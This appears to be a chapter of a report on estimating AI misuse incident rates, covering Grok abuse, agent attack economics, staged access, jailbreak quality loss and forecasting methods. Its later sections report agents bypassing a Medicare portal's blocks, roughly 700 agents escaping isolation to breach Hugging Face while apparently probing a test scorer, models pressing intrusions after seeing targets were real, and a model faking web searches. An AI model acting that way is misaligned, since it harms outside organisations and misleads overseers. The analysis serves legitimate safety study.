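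Later evidence is mixed. X claimed that its measures had halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", but the Commissioner objected that nobody could tell what total had been halved. Virginia and Oregon, which sued in November 2026, allege that reported cases of Grok-generated child sexual abuse material increased between December 2025 and June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States Over Grok AI*. An increase in reports could mean more abuse or better reporting, and no court has tested the allegation yet.

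Attackers also move between companies' models. Suppose 1,000 people attack model A and 100 attack model B. Model A's developer adds a safeguard that makes 800 of its attackers give up on it, and 200 of those 800 switch to B. The number of attackers falls by 80% on A and triples on B, even though B's developer has changed nothing. Across both models, it falls from 1,100 to 500, or about 55%. A's developer would overstate the benefit to the public if it reported the 80% drop, and B's developer would need a new estimate.

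The Centre for Information Resilience observes that ChatGPT and Google's image generator Nano Banana were "far less visibly abused at scale" than Grok, and infers that even basic safeguards can work. That is plausible, but some of the difference may be due to what outsiders could see, because Grok published its images in open threads, while most people use the other two in private.

Malicious users can also move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One such user in the Talos logs, for instance, switched to an uncensored model. The operator of a commercial chatbot may count that departure as a success for its safeguards, but the person's later attacks won't appear in any company's ban totals, because no company can ban people from a model they run themselves.

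### Agents with more access

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that it could fill out forms and navigate web pages "often at superhuman speed", as Fortune (2026) reported. Someone who hijacks a chatbot that can only write gets some text. Someone who hijacks an agent that is logged in to its user's email or bank account might get data or money. The attack is worthwhile if

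*probability of success × payoff > cost of the attempt*

Suppose each attempt to break a chatbot costs the attacker $2 and succeeds 1% of the time. If a success is worth $50, the expected payoff is 50 cents, so the attacker has no financial reason to try. If the developer then replaces the chatbot with an agent whose access is worth $1,000 to a thief, the expected payoff rises to $10. Halving the success rate lowers the payoff to $5, which is still more than the $2 cost, so people will attack the agent even though it is harder to break than the chatbot. The developer would have to push the success rate below 0.2% to make the attack unprofitable.

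Few criminals do this calculation exactly, and it should also include the risk of arrest. But it shows why a base rate from a chatbot shouldn't be applied to an agent built on the same model. For agents that browse, the payoff also affects how many people plant malicious instructions on web pages, and the worked example covers their recent growth.

### Staged access

X restricted Grok's image tools after people had begun abusing them. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to decide in advance who can use their most dangerous capabilities.

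OpenAI first offered Astra to selected organizations in its Daybreak program and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers and software developers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the broadly released version will review code and fix security flaws but refuse more advanced requests, such as writing a program that shows how to exploit a flaw. OpenAI restricted that work to a group of testers at first and planned to widen access for defenders later.

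Anthropic took a similar approach in the same week by releasing one model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 as the version for general use, with additional safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards, and only certain US organizations can use it, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

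An analyst needs separate estimates for the restricted and public versions of a model. Suppose the restricted version, which only approved organizations can use, complies with 60% of attacks, and the public version with 2%. Suppose also that 1 in a million conversations with the restricted version is an attack, compared with 1 in 10,000 with the public version. In 100 million conversations each, the restricted version would have 60 successful attacks and the public version 200. The restricted version would have fewer successful attacks despite its much higher attack success rate, though each of its successful attacks might do more damage.

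If the developer then opened the restricted version to everyone without changing its safeguards, the same number of conversations would include 6,000 successes. A good record among approved users is therefore little evidence of what will happen at the next stage. Because the base rate among approved users is so low, a single dishonest employee or stolen login could also raise it considerably.

Staged access can also make the success rate harder to interpret. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed certain risky requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A red team that attacked Fable 5 with those requests would have been testing Opus 4.8 much of the time. Its results would not apply to someone who avoided the handover.

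### What to monitor and how often to re-estimate

Reassessing risk on a fixed schedule is too slow for some of these changes. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) notes that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. According to the Canadian findings, X also waited until March 2026 to add Grok's July 2025 image model to its privacy assessment. UK law more sensibly requires platforms to update their risk assessments before any significant change to the service. Ofcom, the UK regulator, is investigating whether X did so, among other questions (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

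For AI systems, significant changes should include a new audience, a lower price, a new way to share results, and any new permission for an agent. Between such changes, a developer can monitor:

- attempted attacks as well as successful ones, with separate counts for each product and type of harm, and with people reading a sample of the flags;
- the number of accounts sending nearly identical prompts, since a sudden rise suggests that a jailbreak has spread;
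- how many banned users return, judging by payment details or other links between accounts;
- forums and chat groups where people exchange jailbreaks;
- new safeguards or shutdowns at rival services.

How often to redo the estimate depends on how fast attacks are growing. If they double every *d* days, a *t*-day-old estimate will be too low by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of 30 days, a 90-day-old estimate is too low by a factor of eight. The increase in Grok's images between the two nine-day periods equals a doubling every 2.4 days, though much of it probably came as a sudden jump. No team can redo a careful estimate that often. A practical schedule would be an automated count every day and a full estimate every quarter, with an extra full estimate before each significant change and whenever the daily count moves more than chance would explain.

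Chance explains little of a large change in the count of a common attack. If a developer normally sees 100 a day, independent of one another, the count will usually stay between 80 and 120, so the developer should investigate a count of 150 immediately. Changes in the rate of rare attacks are much harder to detect from counts. A developer that expects four a month has about a 5% chance of seeing eight or more when nothing has changed, and if the true rate doubled, it could easily see only five or six. For the rarest and most harmful attacks, a developer should re-estimate their rate when it changes who can use the system or what the system can do, without waiting for the count to rise.

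## From a successful attack to a recorded incident

A red-team test ends when a judge counts an attack as successful. In real use, a successful attack leads to an incident only if the output is good enough to use, the attacker acts on it, defences outside the AI system fail, and someone is harmed. The incident enters the public record only if people notice the harm, trace it to the AI system and report it.

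Each step has a probability that is conditional on all the earlier steps. The table follows 10,000 successful attacks on an invented system.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The output is correct and useful | 60% | 6,000 |
| The attacker acts on it | 10% | 600 |
| Other defences fail | 20% | 120 |
| Harm follows | 25% | 30 |
| Somebody notices the harm | 50% | 15 |
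| Somebody attributes it to the AI system | 40% | 6 |
| Somebody reports it publicly | 50% | 3 |

The first four probabilities multiply to 0.3%, which is the harm per success in the formula for incidents. The last three multiply to 10% and affect only how much of the harm outsiders can count. An analyst who divided the 3 recorded cases by the 10,000 successes would estimate harm per success at 0.03%, a tenth of the true figure.

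The probabilities also differ between kinds of attacker. The 10% in the second row could describe a population in which nine in ten useful outputs go to curious testers who never act on them, and one in ten to criminals who always do. An analyst estimating the risk from criminals alone would then have to replace the 10% with 100%.

### Loss of quality under a jailbreak

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a wrong answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss of quality in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Checking whether a model's bomb instructions would work is difficult, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then jailbroke them. Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusals on maths, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. A judge who checked only for compliance would have counted the wrong answers as successes.

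The loss is much smaller in stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five of Anthropic's Claude models and compared their scores on five sets of science questions with their normal scores. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason, and the strongest attack lowered its score by 2%. The researchers recommend that developers stop relying on this loss when they argue that a model is safe. Their advice is more credible because they work at Anthropic, which could have used that argument itself.

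The true loss may be somewhat larger than these figures. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten wordings of the questions and reported the best score, but an attacker without the answers couldn't tell which wording was best. The questions were also multiple-choice, so a model can earn some points by guessing. If a jailbreak lowers a score from 85% to 60% on questions with four options, the drop is 29% of the original score. It is 42% after subtracting from both scores the 25% that guessing alone would earn.

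Jailbreaks reduce performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that required the least. In a preliminary test of an agentic task, the loss was 40%, even with a version of Opus 4.6. Small errors could add up in such tasks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake 67% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy to 95% per step, it completes all 20 without a mistake only 36% of the time.

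### A laboratory trial with novices

Even a correct answer doesn't help someone who can't carry out the instructions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this step with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

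The participants used models without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring what happens after a successful attack.

Access to AI made no clear difference to how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The most notable difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but even that gap could have been due to chance.

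Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter, or it could have more than doubled it. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, which is another reason for caution.

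The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on such a rare outcome. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that AI didn't help.

Other observations suggest why strong scores on biology questions didn't lead to success in the lab. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

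The result is weak evidence about 2026 models. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. A newer model that made fewer mistakes with genetic sequences would remove one of the obstacles found in the trial, but we can't tell from the trial how many more people would then succeed. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk, partly because both the models and people's skill in using them will change.

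The trial also does not show what trained biologists could do with AI, and it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. An analyst could use the 1.4 as a rough starting point for novices with mid-2025 models, but should keep the whole interval.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Some attackers would succeed without AI, as the participants who didn't have it illustrate. Uplift excludes these cases because it is the harm expected with the AI system available minus the harm expected without it. An incident rate includes them if the attacker used the system.

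Suppose 1,000 people attempt some harmful project, and 1% would succeed without AI. If AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, about 14 succeed instead of 10. An incident database could correctly list 14 cases in which AI played a part, but the uplift is only about 4. At the two ends of the trial's interval, between 7 and 26 people would succeed, which puts the uplift anywhere from −3 to +16. (Applying a figure for one laboratory task to a whole project is a simplification.)

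The incident rate measures how often a system takes part in harm, but someone deciding whether to withdraw the system needs to know the uplift.

### Defences outside the AI system

An attacker who gets useful output from a model still has to get past defences that the AI developer doesn't control. In the Talos logs, for example, a model ran a password-guessing attack that never found a working login, and Google limited the messages from another user's bulk mailing system. The developer's red team can't measure how often such defences work, and other companies can strengthen or weaken them at any time.

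One successful attack can also harm many people. Suppose a scammer gets a chatbot to write a convincing message and sends it to 10,000 people. Spam filters block 95% of the copies, and 1% of the 500 people who receive one lose money. If each victim counts as an incident, this one success leads to five incidents. Harm per success is then an average number of victims, which can be greater than 1, so an analyst who treats it as a probability will undercount incidents.

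### The Medicare portal

Harm and unauthorized access can go unnoticed for months. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal had blocked some of the agent's requests for information, and the agent bypassed the restriction, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

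Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach only in August, while reviewing what it calls misaligned model activity. Emails and text messages that the Australian government later released show that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, nearly eight weeks after it happened, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, four weeks after that, on September 10.

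OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the security flaw on September 15, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline. The government announced the breach on September 24, 14 weeks after it happened.

The agency hadn't detected the breach itself. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Anyone counting June 2026 incidents in July would have missed this one. A count by disclosure date would have put it in September, where it could look like a new problem.

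### Incidents with no attacker

OpenAI began the review that uncovered the Medicare breach after a much larger incident. In July 2026, the company was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that protect its public products. The AI agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it. According to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories.

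METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The counts are approximate because METR had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and it describes those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, but METR says that any redaction important to its conclusions was explained.

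Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks. On June 27, for example, an alert led staff to an earlier message board that the agents had set up, but they didn't recognise what it meant, and the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop.

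OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) covers a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, models broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

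- Four runs by Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the same company, whose website shared a name with the fictional target. They reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into a third organization's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

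Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure to align the models with human intentions. That explanation fits the first case less well, because in all four runs the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real and continued anyway. The distinction matters for preventing the next incident, but it doesn't change the number of organizations affected.

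None of these cases had a malicious user, so they belong in the last term of the incident formula, which covers incidents with no attacker. A low attack success rate doesn't mean that term is small, since a model that refused every jailbreak could still break into a company while trying to finish an assigned task. OpenAI's decoy test of GPT-6 Astra is closer to what an analyst would need, because it checked whether the model would attack targets outside its task.

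The cases also occurred while developers were testing or using their own models. The Medicare breach, for example, involved an internal agent without the usual public safeguards. A rate per million customer conversations should therefore exclude these cases, while a yearly count of harm involving a company's AI should include them. The clearest solution is to report customer use and internal use separately, each with its own denominator.

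Anthropic's review allows such a rate to be calculated for one kind of internal use. The rate is six in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But the models had been told to break into something and lacked some of their usual safeguards, so this isn't an estimate for customers' agents. Anthropic says its deployed safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI says its own would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Both claims are plausible, but they come from the companies responsible.

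### Why incident databases don't give rates

An incident database collects cases that people have noticed, attributed and reported. General collections, such as the AI Incident Database, rely largely on news reports and reader submissions, which editors check and group by event. Other databases are narrower. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, for example, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and METR adds more as it finds them.

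Like the companies' threat reports, METR's list has no denominator, so a longer list wouldn't show that agents misbehave more often. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents, but that number doesn't show more frequent misbehavior either, since much of the total comes from a large search of old records.

The definition also determines which cases METR lists. A case where a criminal uses an agent to write malware wouldn't qualify, because the agent is doing what its user wants. We therefore can't use the list to judge whether a jailbreak success rate predicts criminal harm well.

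Even with a clear definition, people can count the same event differently. The Hugging Face breach is one incident if we count victims' reports, but about 700 if we count the agents that took part. Anthropic's cases can be counted as three organizations, six test runs, or at least 17 affected systems (the 15 that ran the package, plus one for each of the other two organizations). Analysts need to use the same unit throughout a comparison.

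News coverage adds a further bias. A newspaper may report the first romance scam written by a chatbot but has little reason to report the thousandth. A database that relies on the news could therefore capture a smaller share of cases as a harm becomes more common.

### Correcting for unrecorded incidents

If an analyst can estimate the probability that a harmful event enters the record, the basic correction is

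*estimated events = recorded events ÷ probability of recording*

In the invented system, the probability of recording is 10%, so three recorded events suggest about 30 real ones.

The estimate of 30 real events is very uncertain. Even if the probability of recording an event is exactly 10%, chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 88 for the expected number of real events. If that probability could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the range widens to about 3 to 175.

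The correction doesn't help with an empty record, because dividing zero by 10% gives zero even if some events went unrecorded.

Serious incidents are usually easier to notice than minor ones, so using the same correction for unrecorded incidents at every severity can give a badly wrong total. Suppose there are 1,000 minor incidents, of which 1% enter a database, and 10 major ones, of which 90% do. The database will contain about 10 minor incidents and 9 major ones, so major incidents will seem nearly as common as minor ones. An analyst who assumed that 10% of all incidents were recorded would estimate a total of 190, when the true total is 1,010. Analysts should correct the counts of minor and major incidents separately.

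The probability that an incident is recorded is hard to measure because unrecorded incidents are missing from the database. Researchers can estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between two databases, but if both rely on the same newspapers, they will miss many of the same incidents and the estimate will be too low.

Developers' searches of their own logs are a better second source, because they can find breaches that the victims missed. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations in its review, and neither had noticed the breach. Services Australia hadn't noticed its breach either, but Hugging Face had, so only one of these four victims noticed. Even if the four were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 81%. All four cases also involve intrusions into computer systems, so we can't infer from them how often people notice and report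 a chatbot's part in fraud or harassment.

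## Combining the estimates into an incident rate

The three estimates to multiply are the base rate of attack, the success rate of real campaigns and the harm per success. Hardly anyone has all three, so researchers have tried to measure several factors together or to model the ones they can't measure. The table lists four ways of doing this.

| Route | What it estimates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
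| Replay real conversations with the new model | Bad replies per 100,000 replies | People will ask the new model roughly what they asked the old one |
| Extrapolate from a few attack queries to many | The chance that at least one of many attacks works | Attackers' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries |
| Model attackers' effort | Successful attempts, or damage, per year | Experts can judge how many people will try, and for how long |
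| Learn from past exploitation | The chance that attackers will soon use a known weakness | Somebody has recorded what happened to many earlier weaknesses |

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to forecast an incident rate is to have the new model write the final reply in a random sample of recent conversations. The share of these replies that break a policy is the forecast. OpenAI used this method to estimate harassment by GPT-5.5. Attacks appear in the sample as often as in real use, so the forecast already includes the base rate and no multiplication is needed.

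In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI checked such forecasts against what happened after release. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. On average, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 1.75.

They also tried the conversion that a reader of a red-team report would like to make. For each of nine kinds of disallowed content, they took three earlier models' failure rates on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, the deliberately challenging prompts described earlier, and fitted a line relating those rates to the same models' rates in real use:

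*log(rate in real use) = α × log(failure rate on challenging prompts) + β*

They then used the line to convert GPT-5.4's failure rates. The table compares the results for six of the nine categories.

| Category | GPT-5.4's failures on challenging prompts | Real rate per 100,000 replies | Converted estimate | Replay forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 12.1 | 11.5 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 47.6 | 36.5 |
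| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 18.6 | 25.1 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 53.9 | 92.1 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

No single conversion factor would have turned the failure rate on challenging prompts into the deployment rate. The failure rate was about 1,200 times the deployment rate for violence but only about 60 times for sexual content. The ratio also changes between models. For hate, it was about 1,000 for GPT-5 and about 120 for GPT-5.2.

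Fitting a separate line for each category worked surprisingly well for violence and harassment. It worked worst for non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 failed none of the challenging prompts and the converted estimate was a sixteenth of the real rate. Each line also has two parameters fitted to only three models, so one unusual result can badly skew the fit.

Replay gave the better estimate in six of the nine categories. This is modest evidence, because the researchers corrected an error in the conversion after seeing the real rates, and they do not treat the result as confirmatory.

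Replay had a clearer advantage in predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. When a category's real rate changed by at least half between one model and the next, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13. This comparison is slightly unfair to the challenging prompts, because three of their six misses were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any prompt. Without those ties, the prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases.

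Williams and colleagues also tried a forecast that takes much less work than replay, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. Replay was closer in only 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. It helped more when rates moved, and was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. If a new model resembles the old one and has the same users, the old model's latest measured rate may be the best forecast available.

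Replay consistently underestimated harassment, predicting a little over half the real rate for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If its forecast of 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 was too low by the same proportion, the real rate would be around 100. Readers can make this kind of correction when a developer publishes its forecasts alongside the later measurements.

Replay's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a behavior the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

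Copying the environment is hardest for agents, which edit files and call other services. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had another model simulate what each tool would have returned. When that model had access to the original code and records of past tool calls, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than guessing. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI used a similar simulator to look for agents acting against their users' wishes. Such behaviour belongs to the part of the incident rate that involves no attacker. OpenAI estimated a rate of 0.01% for behaviour at the second-highest severity level and found none at the highest.

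Replay also avoids the problem that models can often recognize ordinary tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of ordinary tests and 5.4% of those from real use. A red team's success rate would be too low if the model behaved better when it suspected a test. The sorting exercise shows that a model can tell tests from real use when asked, but it doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour changes.

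### Attacks that a replay misses

A random sample contains few rare events. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 90% chance of containing no example.

Replay can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet, and it understates the persistence of the attackers it does include. The replayed user messages were written in response to the old model. Someone who gave up after a firm refusal might have continued if the new model had given a half-helpful answer, but the replay stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their result was preliminary and concerned overall rates, which a few determined attackers would barely affect.

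The sample also left out business customers, software that connects directly to the model, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. These exclusions seem more likely to leave out a careful criminal than an ordinary user.

Researchers outside the company can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to publish. The average error rose to a factor of about 2.4, and the forecasts got the direction of change right 64% of the time. Forecasts this accurate are useful for common problems, but people who agree to publish their chats don't represent fraudsters well.

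Even a perfect replay would count bad replies rather than harm, so an analyst would still have to multiply the result by harm per success. The result would already reflect the base rate and the attack success rate, so the analyst should not multiply by either of those again.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test but likely to appear in use, because use involves far more queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to estimate how likely these failures are from near misses. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 looks safe to a tester who asks once, but measuring its 1 in 1,000 chance of complying shows how close the request came to working.

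The elicitation probability, *p*, is the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour on one try. The forecast takes six steps.

1. Collect some test queries of the kind that attackers are expected to send.
2. Estimate *p* for each query, either by sampling many replies or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful sentence.
3. Turn each *p* into a score, *ψ = −log(−log p)*. The score rises with *p*, so the most dangerous queries have the highest scores.
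4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find *S*, the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, *log S = aψ + b*.
5. For a deployment with *n* attack queries, set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score, which gives *ψ = −(log n + b) ÷ a*. (The paper prints this step with the sign of *b* reversed.)
6. Turn the score back into a probability, *p = exp(−exp(−ψ))*. This is the forecast for the most dangerous of the *n* queries.

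The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three distributions, and the Gumbel distribution is the one that produces a straight line in step 4. Jones and colleagues assume a Gumbel distribution, which often, but not always, fitted their data.

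In an invented example, a tester finds that 1 query in 100 has a *p* of at least 0.01% (10^−4), and 1 in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 0.1% (10^−3). Going from 100 queries to 1,000 therefore reduces the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase reduces it by a quarter of what remains. The forecast *p* is 10^−2.25, or about 0.6%, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and about 2% for the worst of 100,000. A tester who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

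To test the method, the researchers had a model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then sent them to versions of Claude. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error on a logarithmic scale was about fiftyfold, so some misses were very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

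Most of those results concern the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but excludes every other wording of the same instructions. A smaller experiment sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

Many queries that are each unlikely to succeed can also make at least one success likely, as repeated attempts do. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 63%.

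The *n* in these formulas is the number of attacks, not the number of conversations, so an analyst still needs the base rate of attacks. For example, if a service has a billion conversations and 1 in 10,000 contains one attack query of the tested kind, *n* is 100,000.

The method also requires the test queries and the real ones to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing both from one pool that a single model had written. Real attackers rephrase their queries after reading refusals, and they copy what has worked for others. The fitted line gives no information about queries from outside the tested pool, however well it fits. Developers could draw test queries from past use or from a trial with a limited group of users, which would help until attackers changed their methods.

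The largest deployments in the experiments were only about a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

### Turning red-team hours into damage per year

Determined attackers do adapt, and for them a better question is how much work an attack takes. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out a model that starts from the hours a red team spends. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns novices who try to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help. The central formula is

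*R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

where

- *R* is the expected damage per year;
- *a* is the expected number of attempts per year, counting only people who spend more than two weeks on one;
- *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt, in money or lives;
- *t* is the time somebody puts into an attempt;
- *f(t)* is the distribution of that time across attackers, so it shows how many give up early and how many persist;
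- *p(t)* is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker puts in time *t*.

The integral is the average chance of success over everyone who tries. Multiplying it by *a* gives an incident rate in successful attempts per year, and multiplying that rate by *D* gives the damage.

The curve *p(t)* has three versions: with no AI assistant available, with an assistant that has no safeguards, and with the assistant as released. Experts estimate the first two. The red team's work is used to calculate the third from the second.

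Members of the red team get a pile of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask. The developer records how long each person takes to get them answered. It tests some safeguards separately, such as account bans, and adds the time they would cost. The result is *E(r)*, the time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. If a novice with an unguarded assistant would make *Q* useful requests per month, then

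*p_released(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)*

In words, the attacker makes the same progress as before but needs *E(r)* longer to do it.

As a hypothetical example, if a novice makes 20 useful requests a month and the red team needs eight hours to get each one answered, a month's requests take 160 extra hours, or about a month of full-time work. Everything then takes twice as long, so the novice gets as much done in four months with the released assistant as in two months with an unguarded one.

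| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success with no AI | Success with unguarded AI | Success with released AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 70% | 0.5% | 2% | 1% |
| 4 months | 20% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 8 months | 10% | 4% | 15% | 6% |
| Average | | 0.95% | 4.1% | 1.7% |

(The 1% in the top row assumes that one month with an unguarded assistant gives a 1% chance.)

With 20 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, expected damage is $1.9 million a year with no AI, $8.2 million with the unguarded assistant and $3.4 million with the released one. The uplift over no AI is therefore $1.5 million a year for the released assistant and $6.3 million for the unguarded one. The incident rate with the released assistant is 0.34 successful attempts a year, or about one every three years.

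The paper's formula for risk with no AI contains a misprint that needs correcting before use. As printed, *p* is the curve for the unguarded assistant, but by the paper's definitions it should be the curve with no AI. Using the printed formula in this example would give an uplift of $3.4 million minus $8.2 million, as if releasing the assistant prevented $4.8 million of damage a year.

The shape of *E(r)* matters as much as its size. A universal jailbreak might take 100 hours to find and almost no time to reuse. The search would take up nearly a third of a two-month attempt but only 8% of an eight-month one, so it would mostly stop impatient people. If safeguards slow an attacker enough, the formula can predict less success with the released assistant than with no AI. A sensible attacker would then stop using the assistant, so the analyst should use whichever curve is higher.

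Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With the example settings, risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, because most attackers were partway through attempts that take months. A developer that can fix its safeguards or withdraw the assistant within one month would therefore act in time.

I would put little weight on the three-month delay. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak leaves the number and timing of attempts unchanged, but the Grok episode and the spread of shared prompts are good reasons to expect more people to try once a method is public. If attempts tripled, risk would eventually triple and would pass the limit sooner. The delay also depends on the harm being slow to carry out. Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about attacks that take only a few requests or a few days.

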